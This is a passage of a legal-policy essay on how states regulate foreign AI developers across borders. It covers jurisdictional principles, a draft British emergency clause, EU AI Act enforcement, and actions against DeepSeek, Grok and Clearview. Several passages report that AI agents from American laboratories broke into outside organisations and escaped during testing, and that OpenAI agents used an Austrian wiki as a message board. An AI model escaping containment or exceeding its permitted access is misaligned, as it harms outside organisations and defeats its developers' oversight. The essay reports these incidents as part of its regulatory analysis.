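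A British court or a foreign government would probably accept a rule that requires a lower probability of harm when the possible harm is greater. No international court has adopted this rule for jurisdiction, so Britain would be asking to extend the law. That request would be more reasonable if it were based on a written test result rather than a general fear of advanced AI. But if Britain wants to act before release, it should not rely on the effects principle alone.

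### Protecting the state

The protective principle avoids part of this problem because it lets a state act before any harm occurs. It also has a long history. Loder, who otherwise wanted criminal law to stop at the border, described a tendency to make an exception for offences against a state's security or credit. The majority in *Lotus* also mentioned crimes against public safety as a possible exception.

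The developer's best argument is that its conduct falls outside the definition of the protective principle. Transnational Litigation Blog quotes the Restatement (Fourth), under which the principle covers conduct "directed against the security of the state" or against a few other fundamental interests. A company that releases a general-purpose model directs its conduct at customers, whereas spies and saboteurs direct theirs at a state. On this reading, Britain could use the principle against a person who attacks the grid but not against the company.

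One reply is that every state may punish people who forge its banknotes, even though most forgers want money and have no wish to weaken the central bank. "Directed against" must therefore describe what the act threatens, whatever the person's motive. The company could answer that it is more like the maker of a printing press than a forger, because forged banknotes have no innocent use, whereas millions of people would use its model for legitimate work.

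This difficulty is serious, and greatest when a regulator objects to a model's general abilities. It is smaller when AISI has found a particular weakness, sent the developer a working demonstration against British equipment, and asked for a repair, because the company then knows what it is about to release. That knowledge does not make the company hostile, but a government has a much stronger claim to protect itself from a specific danger than from powerful AI in general.

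The principle also covers only some threats. It applies to attacks on the electricity supply, military systems or the machinery of government, and probably to weapons that could kill large numbers of people, but not to copyright, consumer protection or insults to ministers. Governments can easily stretch the principle, so a British act would be more credible if it listed the protected interests itself.

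### Comity: duty or courtesy

Even if Britain has a ground for jurisdiction, A could argue that Britain must defer to it. A has a stronger connection to the developer and an interest in deciding which risks its own companies may take. If international law requires states to weigh such interests, a British law that ignores them is unlawful.

American lawyers once accepted the main premise, that international law obliges states to weigh their regulatory interests against those of others. The Restatement (Third) took this position in 1987, but the Restatement (Fourth) rejected it because it lacked support in state practice and *opinio juris* (states' belief that the law requires them to act in a certain way). The *Intel* judgment is consistent with the later view. Intel warned that European jurisdiction would lead to conflicts with other competition authorities and expose companies to double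 punishment, but the court rejected its objection without weighing China's interests against Europe's.

Comity is therefore a courtesy at the international level, but national courts sometimes give it legal force. In *Empagran* (2004), a case about a worldwide vitamin cartel, the US Supreme Court refused to apply American antitrust law to injuries that foreign buyers had suffered abroad, independent of any harm in the United States. The court thought Congress would not have wanted to impose its policies on other countries in "an act of legal imperialism". According to Transnational Litigation Blog, American courts now disagree about whether to dismiss securities claims that are "predominantly foreign". The Second Circuit may dismiss them, but the First and Ninth Circuits reject that approach.

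A would also have trouble showing a real conflict in many AI cases. In 1993 the US Supreme Court allowed antitrust claims against London reinsurers whose conduct Britain permitted, because the reinsurers could have obeyed both countries' laws. If A allows a release and Britain forbids it, a developer can also obey both by delaying the release. It could not obey both if A ordered the release or forbade the developer to comply with the British ban.

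Courtesy still has practical value. If Britain sends its evidence to the host state, A, and asks it to act first, A has less reason to complain and may solve the problem. Serdy also worries that a state with a weak connection to an event could impose its own law merely by acting quickly. Emergency powers make this more likely because they are designed for quick action.

### People who had no say in the law

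The objection from self-determination rests on two UN human rights covenants, which recognise that every people has the right to determine its own political status and development. On one reading, this includes the right to choose the laws that apply on its territory. A foreign law that the people has not accepted is then a form of foreign rule, even if its purpose is benevolent and nobody enforces it. The effects and protective principles do not require people abroad to have accepted the law. On this reading, a state therefore may not rely on either principle alone to regulate foreigners abroad, which would make many familiar laws unlawful.

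The argument is persuasive partly because European powers once placed their own subjects in China, Japan and the Ottoman Empire under European law. Today, mostly large, rich states can make foreigners take their laws seriously, so effects-based jurisdiction gives small countries little benefit and exposes them to rules from Washington, Brussels or Beijing. Britain could not comfortably claim this power over American or Chinese developers while denying China the same power over developers in London.

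The objection does not apply when a state regulates its own citizens abroad or enforces rules that the foreigners' own country has already accepted by treaty or custom. States can therefore punish foreigners for hijacking aircraft or bombing trains. The objection does apply when a law goes further than the treaty. For example, American law also punishes many kinds of material support for terrorists, which can include help that is legal where it is given.

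An AI clause would have the same problem. Nearly all states have joined the treaty against biological weapons, and many have agreed to criminalise hacking. But few have accepted a separate ban on publishing a model that might help someone make a weapon. Britain could therefore claim only that its order supports an aim that A already shares.

A more general reply is that people in Britain had no say either. They cannot vote in A, but A's decision to permit the release may leave them without electricity or expose them to an epidemic. If people should have a voice in decisions that seriously affect them, then A is also ruling over outsiders when it ignores the danger. The two cases are not quite equal, because a British order restricts A's company directly while A's inaction only creates a risk. But briefly delaying one model would reduce A's self-government much less than a disaster that A's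 voters never had to consider would reduce Britain's.

Supporters of the objection can reply that Britain could instead control imports, negotiate, or hold A to its duty to take reasonable care that activities on its territory do not cause serious harm abroad. These options are better in ordinary conditions, which is a good reason not to use extraterritorial law for routine regulation. They are less useful when a release is five days away. Even then, acting alone is most defensible when the host state cannot or will not prevent the harm.

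The objection from self-determination probably fails under current law. More than 130 countries have competition laws, many of which apply to conduct abroad, and few international lawyers think self-determination makes those laws illegal. The objection deserves more weight as a political one, especially when A's legislature has debated the risk and chosen to accept it, because an emergency order would then override a democratic decision rather than fill a gap in A's law.

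### Parliament's power and the courts' presumption

None of these arguments would allow a British court to strike down an act of Parliament, because Parliament is sovereign, which in British constitutional law means that it can make any law it likes. The constitutional lawyer Ivor Jennings gave the example of Parliament making it an offence to smoke in the streets of Paris. French police would ignore the law, but an English court would have to apply it to someone who had smoked in Paris and then came to London.

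The main difficulty is persuading a court that Parliament meant the law to apply abroad. Judges presume that an act applies only within the United Kingdom unless its words or purpose show otherwise. The Supreme Court applied this presumption in *KBR v Serious Fraud Office* (2021). The Serious Fraud Office, which investigates complex financial crime, was looking into suspected bribery involving a British subsidiary of KBR Inc, an American engineering company, and wanted documents that the parent company held abroad. When an executive of the parent came to London for a meeting, officials gave the executive a notice demanding the documents.

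The notice relied on a 1987 act that let the agency demand documents from the person under investigation "or any other person". A lower court thought this could include a foreign company with a sufficient connection to Britain. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed and refused to add a "sufficient connection" test that was not in the act. KBR Inc had never carried on business in the United Kingdom, and nothing in the act's wording showed that Parliament meant to cover foreign companies' documents abroad. Parliament had also created a system for requesting evidence through other governments, with safeguards that the agency's method would have bypassed.

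A developer could use *KBR* against the Oxford clause, because "companies" is a general word, like "any other person". Harmful effects on the United Kingdom can come from a developer in London as well as from one in California, so the reference to them does not prove that Parliament intended to bind both. The developer would probably lose if the act's other provisions and stated purpose were clear, but it would be better to settle the question before an emergency. ControlAI's draft bill has a bigger problem. Its emergency directions set no territorial limit, and after *KBR* a court might well confine them to the United Kingdom.

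Parliament could solve this by stating expressly that the law applies abroad. It would have to say so for each relevant power, because a court could otherwise decide that the power to stop a release applies abroad but the power to demand documents does not. The act should also explain how the emergency power relates to requests for help from foreign regulators. Otherwise a judge could conclude, as in *KBR*, that Parliament meant officials to rely on those requests instead.

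Parliament is legally free to extend its laws abroad, but some extensions would be unwise. Shemtov's *Against Extraterritorial Reach* opposes applying British copyright rules to the training of models overseas. Training abroad has a weak connection to Britain if the only complaint is about which texts a company copied there, but a stronger connection exists when a company releases a model that can attack British infrastructure. A clause should therefore cover releasing and operating dangerous systems, and cover training only if the training itself creates the danger.

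### The American presumption and due process

The United States has a similar presumption, which would matter if Congress wanted its own power over a Chinese developer, for example. Congress can regulate conduct abroad, but federal courts look for a clear indication that a law does so. If they find none, they identify the provision's "focus", the conduct or interest it is about, and ask whether the case is domestic. Three Supreme Court cases illustrate this.

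In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), Australian investors alleged fraud over shares they had bought in Australia. Some of the alleged deception had happened in Florida. The Supreme Court held that the relevant law focused on purchases and sales of securities, so the place of the deception did not matter. The claim failed because the purchases were in Australia. Lower courts had allowed cases when foreign conduct had significant effects in the United States, but the Supreme Court rejected that approach where Congress had not indicated that a law applied abroad.

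*RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016) concerned a law against organised crime. European governments accused an American tobacco company of joining an international money-laundering scheme. The court found that the law's criminal provisions applied abroad to some extent, because several of the crimes they listed expressly applied abroad. But as in *KBR*, the foreign reach of one provision did not extend to another, and private plaintiffs suing for damages had to show an injury in the United States.

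*Abitron v. Hetronic* (2023) made the test stricter. Hetronic, an American maker of radio remote controls, had won about $96 million from foreign companies that copied its products and sold most of them in Europe. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the conduct relevant to the law's focus had to take place in the United States, and that an effect there was not enough.

If Congress wrote that "no person" may release an AI system that poses a catastrophic risk, the phrase would be too general to count as a clear indication that the law applies abroad. Even if the law's focus is protecting Americans, *Abitron* requires relevant conduct in the United States, and the developer may have published the model from a server in Hangzhou. The law might cover an American company that hosts a copy, but not the original release. Courts more readily infer foreign reach for crimes against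 the government itself, as the Supreme Court did in 1922. Congress could avoid the dispute by including one sentence that mentions conduct outside the country.

The developer might still invoke due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. American courts normally require a defendant to have some minimum contacts with the place where it must answer a claim. A foreign laboratory with no American office, staff or customers may have none. (It might also invoke the First Amendment's protection of speech.)

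*Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization* (2025) weakened the due-process objection. American victims of attacks in Israel and the West Bank, and their relatives, had sued the PLO and the Palestinian Authority. A 2019 federal law treated both organizations as consenting to the jurisdiction of American courts if they did certain things, such as making payments connected with attacks that had injured or killed Americans. An appeals court found the law unconstitutional. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that the Fifth Amendment, which limits the federal government, does not impose the same minimum-contacts test that the Fourteenth Amendment imposes on the states.

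The Fourteenth Amendment's stricter test exists partly to protect American states from each other. The federal government has its own foreign policy and wider authority abroad, so Congress could pass a similar law for foreign AI developers and have a better chance of bringing them before a federal court. California could not rely on *Fuld* to do the same under SB 53, because the Fourteenth Amendment still applies to it.

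*Fuld* leaves the question open for AI. The 2019 law named two organisations, gave them warning, and covered a subject of obvious importance to American foreign policy. A law that summoned every foreign developer with a capable model would be much broader, and the court expressly left the outer limits of the Fifth Amendment undecided. *Fuld* was also about a court's power to hear a case against a foreign defendant. A developer could separately argue that it is unfair to apply American law to its conduct at all. In criminal cases that raise this argument, some appeals courts require a connection with the United States, while others ask only whether the prosecution is arbitrary or fundamentally unfair. If a developer deliberately released a model after a direct warning, that would help the government under either test.

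### What the clause would have to say

A British clause that took account of these objections could read roughly as follows:

> The Secretary of State may direct any person, in the United Kingdom or elsewhere and of any nationality, not to release or operate an AI system, if:
>
> (a) test results or comparable evidence show a foreseeable and material risk that the system will materially contribute to mass casualties in the United Kingdom, or to the disabling of its essential services or defence;
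>
> (b) the Secretary of State has sent that evidence to the person and to the state where the person is, and has asked both to act;
>
> (c) neither has taken effective action within 48 hours, or less if the harm is likely to occur sooner; and
>
> (d) the direction goes no further than necessary to prevent the harm.

"In the United Kingdom or elsewhere" addresses the presumption in *KBR*. "Materially contribute" covers misuse by third parties without including every remote consequence, and the reference to evidence makes the clause narrower than "could". The listed harms are severe enough to support both the protective principle and the effects principle. International law does not clearly require the request to the host state, but making it would make the order easier to defend to foreign governments and to people who had no vote on it.

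The act should also include a defence for a developer whose own state legally requires it to do what Britain forbids. American employment law similarly protects American employees abroad from discrimination, but excuses an employer if the law of the country where they work requires the discrimination. A developer could not use the defence merely because its government permitted the release. A hostile government could still exploit the defence by ordering the developer to proceed. Parliament would have to decide whether to accept that loophole or force a developer to break one country's law.

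Meeting these conditions takes time. If a developer announces a release in five days, the request for help uses two of them, leaving three for the lawyers on both sides. Britain would therefore need to prepare its evidence and a draft order before the host state stops answering.

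## Closing the market: the EU AI Act, DeepSeek and Grok

A government can act faster when it regulates sales in its own market, because it does not have to wait for a response from abroad. It sets conditions for offering an AI product to its residents, and if a developer breaks them, it can fine the company or tell app stores and internet providers on its own territory to cut the product off. But the developer may carry on as before everywhere else. Regulating sales also has a firmer legal basis than giving orders to a company that sells nothing in the country. A sale in Europe is conduct in Europe, so the EU can regulate it without relying on the effects test from *Intel*.

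The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is the broadest set of such conditions, but governments have used older laws in the most urgent cases so far. Italy applied data protection law to the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025. A year later, Indonesia and Malaysia used their powers over internet services to block Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI.

### Whom the AI Act covers

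Article 2 of the Act covers every provider that places an AI system or a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based and whether or not it charges for the product.

The article also covers companies abroad if people in the Union use the output of their AI systems. For example, if a recruitment firm in Singapore uses software to rank job applicants for a factory in Poland, the Act applies because the factory uses the ranking in the Union, even if the firm has sold no software there. This rule mentions only AI systems, meaning finished products such as the ranking software. The Act's duties on large-scale dangers, such as cyberattacks and loss of control, fall on providers of general-purpose models, the trained models inside such products. A provider has those duties only if it has placed the model on the Union market.

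According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the rules still apply when a provider builds its model into a system instead of releasing the model itself, or uses it internally for work that is essential to serving customers or that affects the rights of people in the Union.

The Act excludes systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes. It also excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. A provider must tell the Commission once it knows that a model in development will belong to the most advanced class, so officials may learn about a dangerous model months before they have clear authority over it.

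Foreign providers of general-purpose models must appoint an authorised representative in the Union before offering their models there. The representative keeps the technical documentation for ten years after the model's release and responds to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. If the provider breaks its obligations, the representative must resign and tell the AI Office why. Providers of open-weight models under a free licence need no representative unless the model poses systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale danger from the most capable models.

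Requiring a representative in the EU solves the problem British investigators had in *KBR*, where the parent company had no presence in the country. But the representative can be a small firm serving many clients, and the Act's fines for model providers fall on the provider. The EU gets an address and a set of documents, but it still needs to be able to take away something the developer values.

### What the Commission can demand

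Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models directly, without going through national regulators. It has four main powers:

- Under *Article 91*, it can demand documents and any other information it needs to check compliance.
- Under *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate a model if that information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint outside experts.
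- Under *Article 93*, it can request that a provider reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.
- Under *Article 101*, it can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission can fine a provider that gives misleading answers, refuses access, or intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a request. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million.

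The Act's wording would let the Commission move quickly in an emergency. The Commission must complete an evaluation before it can require measures against a systemic risk, but the text sets no such condition for a recall, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate". The AI Office may, but need not, hold a formal dialogue with the provider first. A fine takes longer, because the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply, and the company can then go to court. A developer that refused a recall would therefore face no penalty in the first week. The threat of a fine works on companies that expect to do business in Europe for years.

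A recall under the Act also covers only the Union market. Under Article 93, the Commission could make a developer disable a model for customers in Germany, but not in Brazil.

### The first requests

On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal demands, each titled "Simple request for information". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) puts the number of recipients at more than thirty. Most recipients had not been talking to the AI Office informally. One set of questions dealt with safety and security and the other with copyright and transparency. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the requests were less simple than their title suggests and that providers of systemic-risk models got extra questions. Mätzler's firm acts as a representative for such companies and had found the AI Office very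 cooperative until the requests went out.

The timing drew attention because AI agents from American laboratories had just broken into outside organisations during tests. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that providers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing the Euronews report, adds that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

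Lawyers told reporters that the Act does not cover these incidents, because the agents escaped during testing and the Act excludes testing before release. The Commission could reply that both companies already sell powerful models in Europe and must assess and reduce the risks of those models. How well a company contains its agents is relevant evidence of whether it does so, whichever model escaped. This argument would justify questions about containment, but perhaps not an order to stop testing an unreleased model. The Commission could also argue that the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and that an agent inside another company's servers has plainly reached the real world. This second argument is weak, because the Act uses "real-world conditions" to refer to planned trials outside the laboratory, and nobody planned these escapes.

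The EU has used only the mildest of its new powers on foreign providers. By early December the European Commission had announced no recalls or fines. The Commission calls informal "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice and reserves its formal powers for when talks fail. It has strong leverage over OpenAI and Anthropic, which have offices and many paying customers in Europe. It would have much less over a company with no offices or customers there. Clearview AI, an American face-recognition company, has left European fines unpaid.

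### When companies follow one market's rules everywhere

The EU hopes that the Brussels Effect will also change products outside Europe. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, call this the *de facto* effect, to distinguish it from the *de jure* effect, in which other governments copy the European law.

The *de facto* effect depends on whether a developer stays in Europe and whether it sells the same version everywhere. A developer that earns €400 million a year in Europe would stay if following the European rules cost €100 million, but leave if it cost €500 million. If it stays, it could maintain a second version for the rest of the world, without the European restrictions, for €30 million a year. It would sell the European version everywhere if the restrictions cost it only €10 million of business elsewhere, but keep two versions if they cost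 it €200 million.

Siegmann and Anderljung list the conditions that favour selling a single version of a product. The market must be large and its rules stricter than elsewhere. The regulator needs enough expertise to write rules that companies can follow, and customers must be willing to accept a somewhat more expensive or less capable product. Making separate versions must also be expensive, as it is when they diverge early in development and need separate engineering from then on. They expected rules on risk management, record-keeping and cybersecurity to spread this way, particularly for products such as medical devices.

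They were writing about a draft of the Act, before ChatGPT existed, and said only that general-purpose models "may" show the same effect. For such models, the effect depends largely on whether a rule covers how the company builds the model or what answers users receive. A developer trains a model once and keeps its weights in the same few data centres for all customers, so it cannot easily secure the weights or test the model's safety for Europeans alone. But it can filter answers by the user's location with a few lines of code. Rules about testing and security should therefore spread much further than rules about what a chatbot may produce.

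The limited evidence so far fits this. According to the Commission, most of the relevant providers have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which asks for company-wide procedures to assess and reduce risk. The number of signatures may overstate Europe's influence, since several signatories had published similar procedures before the code existed.

Companies have also chosen to stay out of a market or leave it. Meta's April 2025 licence for its Llama 4 models did not grant people and companies based in the EU the right to use them. *Top 10 enforcement patterns in AI regulation* (Sun, 2026) reports that three services that used AI to "undress" people in photographs withdrew from Australia in June 2026 under pressure from the online safety regulator. The regulator objected to the only thing these services sold, so they could not offer an acceptable version.

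Conditions on market access can also raise the legal objections they seem to avoid. The AI Act requires providers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and EU lawmakers meant this to apply even to models trained abroad. Shemtov argues that such a rule has an uncertain legal basis and may not achieve its aims. The EU can answer that providers are not required to sell in Europe.

Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, describes a trade-off. If countries' rules differ, companies can exploit the most lenient ones, but if each country insists on its own strict rules, the market fragments. A company that filters by location can operate under both conditions by offering a different product in each country.

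### Italy, ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, tried closing the market before the AI Act existed. On 30 March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy within days and brought it back on 28 April, after adding clearer privacy information, an age check for Italian users and a form that let people in Europe object to the use of their data for training.

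The Garante did not fine OpenAI until December 2024, 21 months after its first order, when it imposed a penalty of €15 million. Sun reports that OpenAI got the fine annulled on appeal in March 2026 on jurisdictional grounds, without a decision on whether the company had broken the law.

"Jurisdictional" could mean that European law did not cover an American company, which would be a serious setback for extraterritorial regulation, or that Italy was the wrong European country to act. The second explanation seems more likely. Under the EU's data protection law, a company with a main office in the Union deals chiefly with the regulator of the country where that office is. OpenAI set up its European base in Ireland in February 2024, while the Italian investigation was still open, and the Garante sent its file to the Irish regulator when it announced the fine. If Italy was the wrong country, the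 annulment concerns which European regulator should act and does not affect the EU's authority over foreign companies.

DeepSeek had no European office, so any national regulator in the EU could act against it. The company released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and its chatbot quickly became one of the most downloaded apps in the world. On 28 January the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, asked the two Chinese companies behind it what personal data they collected and whether they stored it in China, and gave them twenty days to answer. The app disappeared from the Italian Apple and Google stores the next day. The companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante called the reply completely insufficient and ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data immediately.

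The companies' argument was weak, because European data protection law covers foreign firms that offer services to people in the Union, and Italians had been downloading the app for days. But the Garante could not force DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, to answer, so it depended on the app stores and on DeepSeek's willingness to give up Italian users.

At first, people who had already installed the app could keep using it, and the website still worked. Others could use a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a connection appear to come from another country. Anyone with suitable hardware could also run R1 without DeepSeek's service, because the model's weights were public. Microsoft began offering R1 on its own cloud service on 29 January, the day the app disappeared from the Italian stores. This was no great failure for the Garante, which was worried about personal data going to China, because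 a copy of R1 on a computer in Milan sends nothing there, but the order would have achieved almost nothing if the model itself had been the danger.

South Korea got more cooperation from DeepSeek. On 15 February 2025 the company suspended new downloads there on the advice of the country's privacy regulator, after admitting that it had paid too little attention to Korean law. Existing users kept access during the suspension. DeepSeek stopped sending users' prompts to another Chinese company, let users opt out of having their data used for training, and returned to the app stores on 28 April.

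The Korean regulator gave DeepSeek a reason to cooperate by offering it a way back into the market. Italy had little left to threaten once it had shut the company out. DeepSeek at first refused to cooperate there, but it was evidently willing to deal with an Italian regulator later. Italy's competition authority investigated whether DeepSeek warned users clearly enough that its answers might be false, and closed the case around the beginning of 2026 after the company made binding commitments to improve its warnings.

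### The blocks on Grok

In late December 2025, users of X, xAI's social network, found that Grok would edit photographs of real people to remove their clothes. It was soon producing thousands of sexualised images an hour, some of children, and governments reacted within days.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 January | The European Commission orders X to preserve its internal documents about Grok |
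| 9 January | X limits Grok's image generation on the network to paying subscribers |
| 10 January | Indonesia blocks Grok |
| 11 January | Malaysia blocks Grok |
| 12 January | Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opens an investigation into X |
| 14 January | X announces wider restrictions on images of real people |
| 23 January | Malaysia restores access |
| 26 January | The Commission opens formal proceedings against X under its law on online platforms |
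| 1 February | Indonesia restores access on conditions |

Indonesia and Malaysia needed only the cooperation of their own internet providers to impose the blocks. But users could easily get round them by using a VPN or changing the setting that controls where a device looks up web addresses.

On 14 January X said that Grok's account on X would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in bikinis or similar clothing, for any user worldwide. It also stopped users from generating such images of real people, but only where the law forbids them. Just Security takes the second measure as proof that xAI would do the minimum, country by country. This fairly describes that measure but overlooks the worldwide ban on editing. But reporters soon found that the separate Grok app still produced the images that X had promised to stop.

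The two Asian blocks probably did not cause these changes by themselves. X announced them four days after Indonesia acted, but that week it also faced the British investigation and another by California's attorney general, and American senators had asked Apple and Google to remove X from their app stores. Losing the app stores would have hurt X far more than losing Indonesia. The blocks may have mattered mostly because they showed that governments would act before finishing an investigation. Sun lists "bans move faster than fines" as one of the patterns in AI enforcement worldwide.

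The inquiries were slower and ran into gaps in the law. According to Sun, Ofcom concluded that it could not pursue xAI over Grok because the chatbot is not a service on which users share content with each other. xAI's being a foreign company was not the obstacle. Brazilian authorities decided in February that the company's corrections were insufficient, and Canada's privacy commissioner found in June that Grok's image generator had broken privacy law. The EU has since banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. The ban applies from 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, almost a year after the scandal began.

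### Harm from outside the market

The Grok blocks protected Indonesians who might use Grok much better than those whose photographs might be misused. A man in Texas could still upload a photograph of a woman in Jakarta, generate the image and send it to her employer. Her protection came from X's worldwide restriction on editing, to the extent that it worked, and Indonesia had no power to order that restriction.

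AI agents widen the gap, because they can cause harm in a country without anyone there using them. In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. The wiki's operators had not bought anything from OpenAI, and blocking ChatGPT in Austria would not have kept the agents out. OpenAI did file an incident report with the Commission. The AI Act required it to report serious incidents because it sells its most capable models in Europe.

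A developer that stayed out of the European market would have no such duty. The rule about output used in the Union does not extend the systemic-risk duties to a model that nobody has placed on the market, even if the Commission argued that an attack on a European power grid uses an AI system's output there.

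## Fines that foreign companies did not pay: Clearview AI and 4chan

The threat of losing a market does not deter a company that earns nothing there. The face-recognition company Clearview AI says it has no customers in the European Union. 4chan, an American web forum, has more than a million British visitors a month but no offices or servers in Britain. Regulators in the EU have fined Clearview about €96 million since 2022, and Ofcom has fined 4chan £546,000, but neither company is known to have paid anything.

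The 4chan case is about speech, not AI, but it is relevant because the forum's owners raised in an American court the same objection that an American developer would probably raise against a British emergency order.

### A search engine for faces

Clearview's software searches the web for pictures of faces and copies them, along with details such as the page title, the link and any location data. A neural network converts each face into a vector, a list of numbers that describes features such as the distance between the eyes, and the company groups similar vectors together. When a police officer uploads a photograph, the software converts that face in the same way and returns the stored pictures that resemble it, with links to their source pages. This account comes from PPC Land, a marketing news site, which drew on complaints by digital rights groups and a 2020 investigation by the *New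 York Times*. Clearview now claims to have more than 60 billion photographs, according to noyb, an Austrian privacy group.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, covers foreign companies that monitor the behaviour of people in the Union, even if they sell nothing there. The Greek regulator relied on this rule in its case against Clearview, whose database can include people in Greece who have never heard of the company.

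### Penalties that nobody has collected

| Country | Announced | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | March 2022 | €20 million |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.5 million |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million |
| France | May 2023 | €5.2 million for disobeying the 2022 order |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million, plus up to €5.1 million if the violations continued |

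The regulators also told Clearview to stop collecting pictures of their residents, and most ordered it to delete the ones it had. France threatened to charge it €100,000 for each day it took beyond two months. Austria's regulator found in 2023 that the company had broken the law but did not fine it.

*How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), by the Greek newsroom Solomon, reported that Clearview had not paid "a single euro" to the EU regulators by April 2025. The Greek tax authority would normally collect such a fine, but it had nothing to seize because Clearview has no business in Europe. No treaty obliges the United States to collect it. A 2021 study for the EU's data protection board had warned that other countries might not enforce GDPR fines.

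The regulators struggled even to deliver their decisions. Greece sent its notice through its foreign ministry to its consulate in New York, where Clearview has its legal address, and the consulate reported in September 2024 that no representative had come to receive it. Italy had the same problem, and its state lawyers suggested hiring an American law firm. Three years after the Italian fine, a member of the Italian authority was still working with the US Federal Trade Commission to officially notify the company, according to Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI*.

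The GDPR was supposed to prevent this by requiring foreign companies to appoint a representative in the EU, as the AI Act now does for model providers. Clearview never appointed one. The rule helps with companies that mostly obey the law, but a company that has decided to ignore the regulator can ignore the rule too.

Greek officials knew they would probably never collect the fine. One told Solomon that the authority had chosen the maximum penalty to "name and shame" the company. This may have affected customers. The Dutch regulator warned Dutch organisations that they could expect large fines for using Clearview, and people in the EU can apparently reach the service only through a VPN. But the pictures are still in the database, and US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, one of Clearview's main clients, can search it for a Dutch citizen's face regardless of what the Dutch regulator has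 ordered.

Clearview also argues that it cannot obey the deletion orders. Hoan Ton-That, its founder and former chief executive, said the company cannot delete photographs of French people because nobody can tell from a public photograph whether a person is French. Clearview partly created this problem itself, and it did tell a German regulator that it had deleted certain data. Still, if the company cannot sort its pictures by country, it could fully obey a French order only by deleting far more than French faces. An order to remove one country's data from a trained AI model could raise the same difficulty, because the developer might have to retrain the model for everyone.

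American law has been more effective. In 2022 Clearview settled a case under an Illinois law on biometric data and agreed to stop selling access to its database to most private companies in the United States. In 2025 a federal court approved another settlement that gave the people in the photographs a claim to 23 per cent of the company, a stake then worth about $52 million. Clearview's offices, investors and police customers are in the United States, so it could not disregard American courts as it had disregarded the Greek consulate.

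### The British rulings on jurisdiction

Britain is the only country in Europe where Clearview has challenged its fine in court, according to noyb. So far the case has been about whether the regulator had authority over the company, and no tribunal has decided whether Clearview broke the law.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, issued the fine and a deletion order in May 2022. Clearview appealed to the First-tier Tribunal and won in October 2023. 11KBW's *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment* explains that the tribunal accepted that the law could apply to a foreign company in Clearview's position, but thought that this kind of activity fell outside the law's subject matter. Clearview's clients were foreign police forces and government agencies, and data protection law does not regulate what foreign governments do.

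The Upper Tribunal reversed that decision in October 2025. Its main findings, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025), were that Clearview's work related to monitoring the behaviour of British residents and that having foreign governments as clients did not exempt it. The Upper Tribunal sent the case back to the First-tier Tribunal to decide whether the fine and the order were justified. Clearview then got permission to appeal, and the Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. It had not ruled by early December.

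*Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) lists three grounds of appeal, taken from the written argument of Privacy International, a charity that supports the ICO in the case. Clearview denies that it monitors anybody. It also argues that its clients' use of its search results to monitor people is not enough to bring it under the law. Finally, it argues that the law does not apply to processing that forms part of a service for foreign states. Privacy International replies that only a state, not a private contractor, can claim state immunity.

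That last dispute matters for AI because leading American developers sell models to their own government. If Clearview wins on this point, such a developer could argue that British data protection law does not cover its work for the American military. The ruling would not automatically extend to a separate AI act, but Parliament would be wise to say in that act whether contractors for foreign governments are exempt. A blanket exemption would be easy to abuse, since almost any large developer could find a government client.

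Clearview says a deletion order could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*), but that would be true only if somebody could make the company comply. Even if the ICO wins in the Court of Appeal, the First-tier Tribunal must still decide the merits, and the ICO would then need a way to collect £7.5 million from a company in New York. Britain has spent more than four years establishing its jurisdiction to prescribe but has not yet tried to enforce the order in America.

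### Making the directors pay

Since the company keeps nothing in Europe, regulators have considered taking action against the people who run it. When the Dutch authority announced its fine, its chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, said it would investigate whether it could fine the managers personally. Directors can be liable if they knowingly let a violation continue when they have the power to stop it. The Dutch authority told Solomon in 2025 that it was looking into this, but refused to release documents about its dealings with Clearview.

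On 28 October 2025, noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. Austria is one of the EU countries that treat some data protection violations as crimes. Prosecutors can act against individuals and use procedures that work across the EU, whereas collecting a GDPR fine depends on finding the company's money. However, noyb can only request a prosecution, and prosecutors may decline.

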